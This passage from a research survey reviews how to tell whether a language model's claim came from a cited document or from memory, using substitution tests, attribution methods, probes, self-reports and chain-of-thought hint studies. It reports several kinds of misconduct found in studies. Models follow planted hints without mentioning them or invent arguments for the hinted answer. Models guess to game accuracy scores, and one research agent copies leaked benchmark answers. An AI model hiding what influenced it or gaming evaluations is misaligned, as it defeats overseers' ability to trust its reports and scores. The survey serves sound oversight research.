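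The researchers explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good explanation of why support checks fail in ordinary use, where the archive record really does say 1931, but it doesn't fit this experiment, because the true value had been removed from every passage. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory claims had a cited passage containing the value in the claim, compared with 96.5 per cent of the cited context claims. A good checker should have detected that difference, but the entailment model gave the memory claims higher support scores on average. The experiment therefore also shows that these checkers are bad at detecting a changed date.

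A similar swap is possible in law, where the source is often a rule or an earlier case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave seven open models the facts of a case and asked for a verdict under one legal authority and then under an unrelated one. On tests using European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions, the verdict changed in 30 to 77 per cent of cases, although the models usually named the right authority. An unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, since the same facts may violate two different articles of a treaty, or neither. In a third test, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent and left the surrounding text in place. The answer changed in at most 22 per cent of cases, but a model that had read the text would have had no reason to change it.

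### Titles and implausible dates

The first version of Abbas and colleagues' test gave rates about twice as high. It replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in the title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the date as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

The researchers discovered the error when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. The judges disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and this error caused 15 of those disagreements. After the researchers changed the titles too and excluded questions containing the value, the rate fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

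The result also depends on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures how strongly a model resists implausible evidence, and they consider the smallest change the best guide to where an answer came from.

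In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date but questioned it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the altered year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The other models rarely or never did this. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the context. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent.

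Even a change in the prompt can affect the memory rate. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4 per cent with no worked examples of cited answers and 12.6 per cent with four. All these rates therefore describe a model in a particular set-up.

### Why the studies' rates differ

The planting and substitution tests can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model reads 1931 in the archive record and then cites every passage that contains "1931". It will fail the planting test, but it will pass the substitution test by answering "1940" when the record changes. A model that produces the date from memory and then cites the passage that best supports it could get the opposite results.

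Even the two planting studies differ in ways that could each help explain why one found 57 per cent and the other about 14. They tested different models. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping a good citation, while Khan and Bhuyan's models could cite only one. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases in which the planted words did not reappear. They planted the four consecutive words with the most letters, while Wallat and colleagues planted the words that the model had attached a citation to, such as an actor's name.

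Abbas and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their rates and those of Wallat and colleagues to values left in titles. The leftover values explain why the rates Abbas and colleagues measured fell, but not why planting gave higher rates, because a planting test does not replace any values.

The choice of models is another reason for caution. The models in the planting and substitution studies all had open weights and, apart from Command R+, had at most about 15 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, the memory rate tended to rise with size, but nobody can safely extend that trend to the strongest current models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a study of what models do when a document contradicts them, found that GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2 per cent of the time in one set-up. Gemini nearly always did the same in that set-up, but only 11.8 per cent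 of the time when the researchers framed the task differently.

Substitution itself could work on closed models too, because it only requires asking the question again with altered passages.

### What deleting passages can show

Many methods delete text instead of changing it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced one of the best known. It splits the context into sentences, deletes a random selection of them, and measures how likely the model is to produce its original statement from what remains. After repeating this at least 32 times with different selections, it fits a simple equation:

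log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *d* is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence *i* contributes to the statement, and *b* is the formula's value when every sentence is missing. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

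Suppose the model has a 95 per cent chance of answering "1931" when its input includes the key sentence of the archive record, and a 10 per cent chance when it doesn't. The weight of that sentence is about 5.1. If the model had already learned about the bridge in training, the chances might be 99 and 97 per cent, and the weight would be only about 1.1.

ContextCite works very well when the model has no other source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it by hiding malicious instructions in documents and letting the model follow them. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential text more than 95 per cent of the time. An ordinary fact is harder to trace because the model may be able to get it from another passage or from memory.

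In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions whose answers appeared more than once in a long document. In one report, for example, the figure of 92 per cent appeared in a chart on page 7, in the text beside it, and in another chart and sentence on page 34. Between 41 and 56 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the location listed in the benchmark, but not when they hid every copy they had identified. A test that hid only one location would wrongly suggest that these answers did not depend on the document. Hiding every copy avoids that mistake, but it doesn't show which copy the model read.

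What a model remembers from training causes a similar problem. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three similar methods on models before and after training them on the material in the context. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rankings of passages before and after training agreed by only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The methods also could not distinguish passages containing information the model had learned in training from other passages.

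Trinh and colleagues treat a drop in a passage's score as a failure, because the passage supports the answer just as well as before. They are right if the score is meant to measure support, but if it is meant to measure influence, the lower score may be accurate, since a model that has already learned the fact needs the passage less. An overseer therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the passage is irrelevant or the model had already learned what it contains.

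Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the claims they had labelled by substitution. The table groups the methods by what they measure and gives their average AUROC across the six models.

| What the methods measure | Number of methods | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed value | 2 | 0.79 |
| How much the passages change its prediction of the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
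| The effect of removing passages or keeping only some of them | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Support from the passages, or the model's preference between answers | 2 | 0.46 to 0.51 |

They also ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, about the same as chance. They argue that deletion is a poor test of provenance because it removes support for a value without offering a different one. Substitution makes the model choose between two values.

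The best methods test only the words or digits in dispute. For the bridge, they would compare the model's predictions at "1931" with and without the passages. If the predictions hardly change, the model already gave the date a high probability without them, so the claim more likely came from memory. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens this signal, because most of the other words have nothing to do with the date.

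But a model that can recall a date may still take its answer from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of its claims. When the passages changed, it followed them in 191 of those cases and repeated its own value in 29. Within this group, the score of one of the best signals fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal mainly shows what the model knew, not what it used. The signal is therefore least useful for well-known facts, where an overseer has most reason to suspect that the model answered from memory.

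### When is it worth flagging a claim?

Suppose an overseer wants to add a warning to claims that probably came from memory. A correct warning prevents a reader from being misled about the source, while a false one casts doubt on a good citation. Let *c* be the cost of missing a memory claim divided by the cost of a false warning, and let *p* be the precision, meaning the share of warnings that are correct. The average gain from each warning, measured in units of the cost of a false one, is:

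pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, *c* is 1, so more than half of the warnings must be correct.

Abbas and colleagues achieved a precision of at most 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. Of 100 warnings at that precision, 45 would help and 55 would do harm. When the errors were equally harmful, flagging had no net benefit on any of the six models.

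The main problem is that memory claims are rare. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 60 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 20 per cent of the others. It will flag about 49 memory claims and 184 context claims, so only about one warning in five will be correct.

The result changes if a missed memory claim is worse than a false warning:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false warning | Precision needed | Net gain from 100 warnings at 0.45 precision |
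|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −10 |
| 2 | 33% | +35 |
| 3 | 25% | +80 |
| 5 | 17% | +170 |

A false warning may waste only the minute it takes to open the source, so a ratio above 1 is often reasonable. But even at a ratio of 3, flagging reduced the weighted total of misses and false warnings by less than 8 per cent on five of the six models, and by 32 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B. At very high ratios, an overseer might as well flag everything. If 13.3 per cent of claims come from memory, flagging every claim is better than flagging none once a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false warning.

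How much a miss matters also depends on what the reader needs. If the archive record does give 1931, a tourist who wrongly believes that the model read it there is hardly affected. But a researcher counting how many of a model's answers came from the archive would get the wrong total.

### When several sources give the same value

An easier way to trace an answer is to look for a match in a list of possible sources. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) shows why this fails when several sources contain the same value. It examined wrong answers about state rules for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Oklahoma's income limit for parents as 41 per cent of the federal poverty level. That was wrong for Oklahoma at the date in the question, but it matched Iowa's current limit and two earlier Oklahoma limits. The model might have confused two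 states or remembered an old rule.

Feng's proof uses two cases in which the same two sources give the same value. The model used the first source in one case and the second in the other. The question, the answer and the list of sources are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those three things must give the same verdict in both. If it names a single source, it will be wrong in at least one case.

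The apparent source of an error can also change as the list grows. Nine models gave 981 wrong answers that they repeated when asked again. When Feng compared these answers with a list of other states' current rules, 58.6 per cent seemed to come only from another state. Adding older rules and other figures for the state in the question reduced that share to 33.1 per cent. Some of the fall was inevitable, because a longer list produces more coincidental matches. When Feng shuffled the answers among the states, the share still fell by about 15 percentage points. The remaining 10 points or so suggest that some of the errors were connected with the state's own records.

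Feng also put another state's limit in the prompt, so that the source of the answer was known. When a model repeated that limit, a random pick from the states that shared it was the right state only 59 per cent of the time.

Feng's proof is about wrong answers, but the same reasoning applies to correct ones. The problem is usually worse there because every accurate source gives the same value. If the archive record, the leaflet and the model's training text all give the date as 1931, the answer "1931" could have come from any of them. An overseer can tell the sources apart by putting a different false date in each document, such as 1940 in the record and 1951 in the leaflet. The new answer would then show which source the model followed, but the model would have to choose between conflicting documents, which it did not have to do the first time.

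## Can a model tell us where its answer came from?

Changing a document and repeating the question takes a second run. It is quicker to ask the model for a source report, which is its own statement of where its answer came from. Courts similarly often let a witness testify on her own word that she was there. A source report is useful to an overseer only if it depends in some way on how the model produced the answer.

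A model could have produced the statement "I took the date from the archive record" in several ways. It might have reread the record when asked, assessed whether it would have given the date without the record, or used some trace left from generating the answer.

### Changing a model's working state after it answers

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested these possibilities on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as "What is the capital of France?" Its instructions were to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. The researchers then asked for the source, and the model had to reply "context" or "knowledge":

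- If the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo, the model answered "Tokyo" and reported "context".
- If the document said that snow melted slowly on the hills, it answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge".
- If the document said that the capital of France is Paris, it answered "Paris" and reported "context".

As a model reads, it stores numbers for each word or part of a word in a key-value cache, and uses them when it processes later words. The numbers depend on the earlier text, so "France" in the question produces different numbers after the sentence about Tokyo than after the one about snow. The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked for the source. The results were the same for all four models.

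| Original document | Edit to the cache | Report before the edit | Reports that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Delete the document | Context | 0% |
| False fact | Replace the document with an unrelated fact | Context | 0% |
| Unrelated fact | Replace the document with the true fact | Knowledge | 0% |
| True fact | Copy in the question and answer from a run with an unrelated or neutral sentence | Context | 100% |
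| Unrelated or neutral sentence | Copy in the question and answer from a run with the true fact | Knowledge | 100% |

After the researchers replaced a document, the model could quote the new one but still gave its old report of where its answer came from. Rereading the document therefore can't fully explain how the model produces these reports.

In the last two rows, the question and answer were worded identically in both runs, and the researchers copied only the stored numbers. A model that had read about snow and answered "Paris" now reported "context", although its document still mentioned only snow. The model can't have inferred this from the document or the answer, because neither had changed. Copying from a run of the same kind had no effect. Source reports in this experiment therefore depended on a trace of the earlier computation.

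The results were nearly as clear with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Copying the question and answer changed 97 to 100 per cent of reports, while deleting or replacing the document left at least 98 per cent of "context" reports unchanged.

Afendulev and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the numbers stored after a supporting document and after an unrelated one. In the two smaller models, adding or subtracting three times this difference reversed at least 98.9 per cent of reports. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent.

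### Availability or use?

This experiment can't show how often source reports are accurate, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. For nearly every model and type of document, at least 92 per cent of runs met this condition. That suggests the reports were usually right when the model answered "Tokyo", which must have come from the document, and when it read the sentence about snow and answered "Paris", which must have come from memory.

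But those two cases are easy, because a trace that recorded only whether the document contained the answer would produce the right report in both. It is harder when the document says "Paris" and the model already knows it. The researchers expected "context" there, but they had no independent evidence that the model had used the document. Similarly, the late-citing system in the bridge example has the archive record but produces 1931 from memory. If its trace records what was available instead of what it used, its source report will be wrong.

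One result suggests that the trace is related to which source the model uses. The researchers applied the same average difference while each model was still answering, to push it away from the source it would otherwise have used. Pushing towards memory switched 71 per cent of one model's answers and 51 per cent of the other's, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Pushing towards the document switched 85 and 73 per cent. Random changes switched about 4 per cent or fewer in three of these four tests and 24 per cent in the other.

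The same numbers therefore affect both which source a model uses and which source it reports. This doesn't show that an ordinary report is right when both sources agree. A better test would be to ask the model for a source report on facts it already knows, then change the document and see which source the answer follows.

A model also needs the original conversation to report where its answer came from. If someone pastes only the question and the answer "1931" into a new conversation, the model has no trace of the run that produced the date, but it may still give a confident reply about the source.

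### Probes

An overseer with access to a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, can look for the source of an answer without asking the model. One way is with a probe, a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something about what the model is doing.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether a model's answer came from its memory or from the context it was given. They first checked whether the model could produce names from Wikipedia passages without seeing the passage. They then removed the names it could produce, so that it had to answer from memory, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to take them from the passage. This gave them thousands of answers with a known source.

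On new examples from the same collection, the best probes had F1 scores of about 0.95 to 0.96 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone was only slightly predictive.

The probes were also between 92 and nearly 100 per cent accurate on two other question sets. One set came with passages and the other without, so a probe that detected only whether there was a passage could have done equally well. Brink and colleagues tested for this by pairing facts in a model's memory with unrelated passages. The probe still classified 92 per cent of the answers as coming from memory. It did worse, scoring 0.72, when the unrelated passage contained the words of the answer. On questions where the context contradicted the model's memory, its F1 score was between 0.77 and 0.81.

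When the answer was in both the model's memory and the passage, the probe attributed 87 per cent of answers to the passage. Nobody knows how many of these attributions were right. Brink and colleagues trained the probe on cases with only one possible source to get reliable labels, but this left its accuracy untested when both sources contain the answer, which is the most common case in practice.

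Probes' warnings are also less reliable because memory claims are rare. With 82 memory claims in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a probe that correctly classified 92 per cent of memory claims and 92 per cent of other claims would be right in only about half of its warnings. If both rates were 77 per cent, fewer than one warning in four would be right.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a passage, and used the difference to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. Predicting this is easy to mistake for finding the source of an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods that used only the probability of the text scored at most 0.60.

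A model trained on a passage may still take its answer from the context. It may also have learned the fact from some other text. Yu and colleagues say that their method does not certify which source a particular answer came from.

Their method also did no better than chance on another benchmark. They attribute this to how that benchmark separates familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. The main test may have had a similar problem. It compared Wikipedia text from before March 2017 with text from after February 2018, so the method may partly have detected how old the text was.

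### How one model decides to cite

A citation is also a kind of source report. Van Dort and Heuss studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add one. They gave the model the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated document. Then they copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones affected the citation.

One question asked for the capital of Uganda, and the document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. This activation seems to have carried a signal that the document mentioned the same country. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, we would expect that activation to matter more.

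They conclude that the model may cite and answer through parallel processes. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not trace how the model produced "Kampala", and the two processes may overlap. They also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with a single short document.

Strengthening the model components that affect citation by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and had almost no effect on the answers. A model's tendency to cite can therefore change while its answers stay nearly the same.

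### Planted hints

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It might seem to be the best kind of source report, because the model can use it to reach the answer.

To test whether it mentions what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again but add a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
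3. If the model switches to B, a person or another model checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used planted cues of this kind in 2023 and found that models often followed them without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the method to models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 per cent of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent.

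Models can also give misleading reasons when the prompt isn't designed to mislead them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The highest rate was 13 per cent, for a commercial model, while the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.04 per cent when it reasoned before answering.

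People can't always tell what influenced their choices either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position.

Young tested 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the hints that changed their answers. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures depend on the method used. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Someone who reads only the answer may therefore miss a source named in the reasoning.

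*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models with two kinds of hint. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the data surrounding the question, while a complex hint required a calculation. For example, a model might have to convert X and D to 23 and 3, add them, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. The remainder, 2, stands for option C.

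All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, and often didn't say so. The researchers measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show only summaries of their newer models' reasoning, so the summaries may have left out some mentions of the hint.

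Complex hints produced much less silent following, close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. Models often wrote out the steps even when they could have done without them, so the drop isn't fully explained by the usual account that models can't do a difficult calculation without writing it down. Some models may also have ignored complex hints because having to reason about a hint made them less likely to follow it.

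The results with complex hints are encouraging for detecting whether a model is carrying out a complicated plan, but less so for finding the source of a date. A model can recall "1931" or copy it from a page without any calculation, so it doesn't have to write down where the date came from.

Training also affects whether a model discloses that a hint influenced its answer. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3 at several stages of its training. After it had learned from example answers, it followed 19 per cent of simple hints and did not disclose their influence in 43 per cent of those cases, after a correction for chance. It sometimes worked out C, noticed that the hint said B, and wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some answers over others, it followed 15 per cent of hints but did not disclose their influence in 57 per cent of those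 cases, and it had begun to invent arguments for the hinted answer.

### Hints that arrive in a document

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message or next to the question, but a system that searches for documents receives much of its information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes using clues about a user's preferences. One scenario involved a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue to the user's politics might come from a profile, an email or a browsing history, and identical text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

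The researchers looked at answers that followed the preference and checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to follow it. A passing mention of the clue did not count. For all 15 models, these decisions appeared less often when the clue came through a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also appeared less often for all 15 when the model had to infer the preference from raw messages than when a summary gave it directly.

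Telling models to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap between the two routes in only seven of them. In one model family, most of the narrowing came from following more of the clues in the user's message without saying so. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

These clues concerned opinions, and a model may treat a date in an archive record differently. Still, the results suggest that a model may not mention a retrieved document in its reasoning, even if it would have mentioned the same words from a user.

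*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of using hint tests to decide whether reasoning is genuine. A model might date a bridge partly from its steel arch and partly from a leaflet, but mention only the arch. Its explanation would be true but incomplete, and an overseer who wants to know the answer's basis would still need to know about the leaflet.

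### Correct answers with bad explanations

A model can also make mistakes in its reasoning and still answer correctly. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check each step of reasoning based on supplied passages. A step failed if the passages neither stated nor implied it. Of the chains of reasoning with at least one failed step, 49.5 per cent still ended in the correct answer.

That figure comes from 437 chains chosen because AI judges disagreed about them, so it may not be typical. But it shows that an overseer can't infer sound reasoning from a correct answer.

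A step can fail in *GRACE* and still accurately show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a passage doesn't mention when a bridge opened, and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931" because it learned the date in training. The step fails because the passage doesn't support it, but the model may really have used that date to reach its answer. Steps can also all agree with the passage without showing how the model reached its answer, if it had reached that answer before writing them.

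Developers sometimes give a model the correct answer and ask it to write the reasoning, often to produce training material for other models. The explanation can't be a record of how the model found the answer, since the model was given it, but it could still be a good argument. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) tested such explanations on questions that require several facts. They frequently failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions the model could answer by itself. They left out key facts, followed faulty paths or added irrelevant steps. Giving the model the evidence helped substantially on one set of questions but less consistently on the other.

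Some of the mismatches may be valid arguments missing from the reference. Even so, an overseer who asks "why is it 1931?" after the model has answered should treat the reply as new writing that needs its own check.

### The source of a memorised claim

When a model answers from parametric memory, even an accurate report of its source may be no more specific than "my training". An overseer may want to know which documents were responsible for the answer, and "source" has more than one reasonable meaning here.

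Suppose that fifty web pages give the bridge's opening date as 1931. All of them copied it from a local history site, which took it from the archive record. The model was trained on the fifty pages but not on the site or the record. Each page may have helped the model learn the date, so someone who wants to know why it says 1931 needs the pages. Checking the date itself requires the archive record, where the claim originated.

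Influence functions estimate how much one training document contributed to an answer. The most direct method would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the results, but that is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function instead estimates what would happen if the document had counted slightly more in training:

change in the answer's log-probability ≈ −aᵀH⁻¹d

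Here *a* describes how the answer's log-probability changes with each model weight, and *d* describes how the model's error on the document changes with each weight. *H* describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights change. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

This method can miss the combined influence of the fifty pages. Removing one page might lower the probability of "1931" only from 97.0 to 96.9 per cent, because the other 49 remain. Each page would have a tiny influence, although the model might not know the date if all fifty were removed.

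In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, and that it fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in reverse order. A page that says "1931 was the year that saw the opening of the bridge" might therefore do little to help a model complete the sentence "The bridge opened in".

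The documents that most influence a model's answer may not state the fact it gives. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google traced facts in a model with 8 billion parameters through a training set of 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but their method for estimating influence was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models became larger and trained on more text.

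OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It doesn't estimate influence, so it is much faster than methods that do, and it shows the matching documents within seconds. This works for the OLMo models because the institute publishes their training data, which runs to trillions of tokens.

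Searching a model's training data for the text of its answer can reveal that the model is repeating a particular sentence, or that a claim appears only on an unreliable website. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim there, and the search can miss a page that makes the same claim in different words. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run this search on their models. Outsiders can still search the web for the claim, which may help establish whether it is right but not where the model learned it.

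## What happens when AI systems are scored on support instead of correctness?

Developers train and choose models based on their scores, so the scoring rule affects how models behave. If only correctness counts, a model can do well by guessing or by finding a test's answers online. Rewarding support discourages some of this, but models can learn to game that score too.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in exams. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

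They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

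The table compares this rule with plain accuracy and with a rule that gives one point only for an answer supported by evidence. Neither of the two models has a document. One is guessing and has a 30 per cent chance of being right, while the other is recalling a date from its parametric memory and has a 95 per cent chance.

| Scoring rule | "I don't know" | Guess | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
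| Penalty, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, threshold 0.9 | 0 | −6.00 | 0.50 |
| One point for a supported answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under correctness scoring, a penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing but still lets a model earn points for answers it remembers correctly, and it requires no information about where an answer came from. A support rule gives the same score to a guess, an answer from memory and "I don't know", so a model neither gains nor loses by guessing. If the checker wrongly accepts one unsupported answer in ten, however, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and becomes worthwhile again. A support rule therefore also needs a penalty for unsupported claims.

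The penalty is a serious alternative to scoring support, but it has two weaknesses. It requires an answer key, so it is useful for training a model but not for a person judging a single answer about a bridge. It also relies on the model to estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is wrongly sure of its guesses will still make them and lose points. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for this overconfidence by comparing a model's error rates at different thresholds.

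Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" if answers are scored only on accuracy.

### Finding the answer key online

Penalising errors also does nothing about right answers that a model gets by finding the benchmark online. Many benchmarks are on the web, sometimes with their answers, and a research agent may come across them during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, and examined the pages it opened.

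On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page with the answer for about a quarter of the questions. It got about 95 per cent of those right, compared with 90 per cent of the questions for which its searches showed no sign of the benchmark. In one case, the agent found the answer on the study website Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

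The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most 4 per cent. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam. But it could answer nearly all the questions without searching, scoring 97 per cent without web search and 99 per cent with it.

A support score wouldn't catch an agent that finds a benchmark question and its answer online. The page fully supports the answer, and changing the page might well show that the agent had used it. The page may even be a good source for someone who only wants the answer. But the benchmark was meant to measure medical reasoning, and a score obtained this way is a poor guide to how the agent will do on questions that nobody has posted online.

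An overseer has to check which page the agent used to notice this. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing agents' search records and testing all agents on the same closed collection of documents. Restricting an agent to respectable sources does not reliably prevent leakage. Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, opened no leaked answers for the licensing exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on a benchmark built from PubMed articles.

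### Requiring evidence before an answer

The case for scoring support is strongest when a model could have checked its answer but didn't. Bronder tests this situation using tables with a missing entry.

The model looked up the missing entry in 41 of the 64 cases and replied in two others that the answer was not established. In the remaining 21 it made unsupported claims, 11 of which were right by luck. It therefore scored 54 for correctness but only 43 for support. When the checking program supplied the missing entries, both scores rose to 64.

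The program needed 21 lookups to correct 10 wrong answers. Looking up only the wrong answers would have taken 10, but a program that could identify them would also have had the right answers.

The model might have changed its wrong answers just because it had a second chance. Bronder tested this in a separate run of 512 responses, 33 of which ended in unsupported claims. For each of these claims, Bronder restored the conversation to the point where the model had made it and continued in three ways:

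- When the lookup ruled out the model's answer, the model withdrew the claim in all 33 cases.
- When the lookup supported the answer, the model kept it in all 33 cases.
- When the lookup returned no information, the model again kept its answer in all 33 cases.

The three lookup results differed by a single character, and its meaning varied from table to table, so the model can't have been following a simple rule such as "withdraw the claim after an A". The model responded to the content of the evidence, and an extra turn without evidence had no effect.

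A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its responses and never made an unsupported claim, so a rule requiring evidence would have had nothing to correct. Bronder ran Gemma with settings chosen for the other model, Qwen3-32B, and Gemma might behave differently with its own recommended settings.

These tasks were also much easier to check than most real questions, since the instructions specified exactly where to look up the missing entry. Bronder didn't measure how often the program would require unnecessary checks in ordinary use, or whether evidence would lead the model to make a claim it had wrongly withheld. The experiment shows that evidence can repair unsupported answers, but not how a model would change if developers trained it to score well on support.

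### Training on steps and training on answers

Early research on this question used mathematics. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also depends on the steps leading to it. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on school word problems. Both led to about the same number of wrong answers, but reaching right answers through sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, either directly or from a model trained to imitate it. Their best system reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from 14.0 per cent in the best earlier work.

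In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems. They trained one model to judge the steps of a solution and another to judge the final answer, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. The model that judged steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for the model that judged answers.

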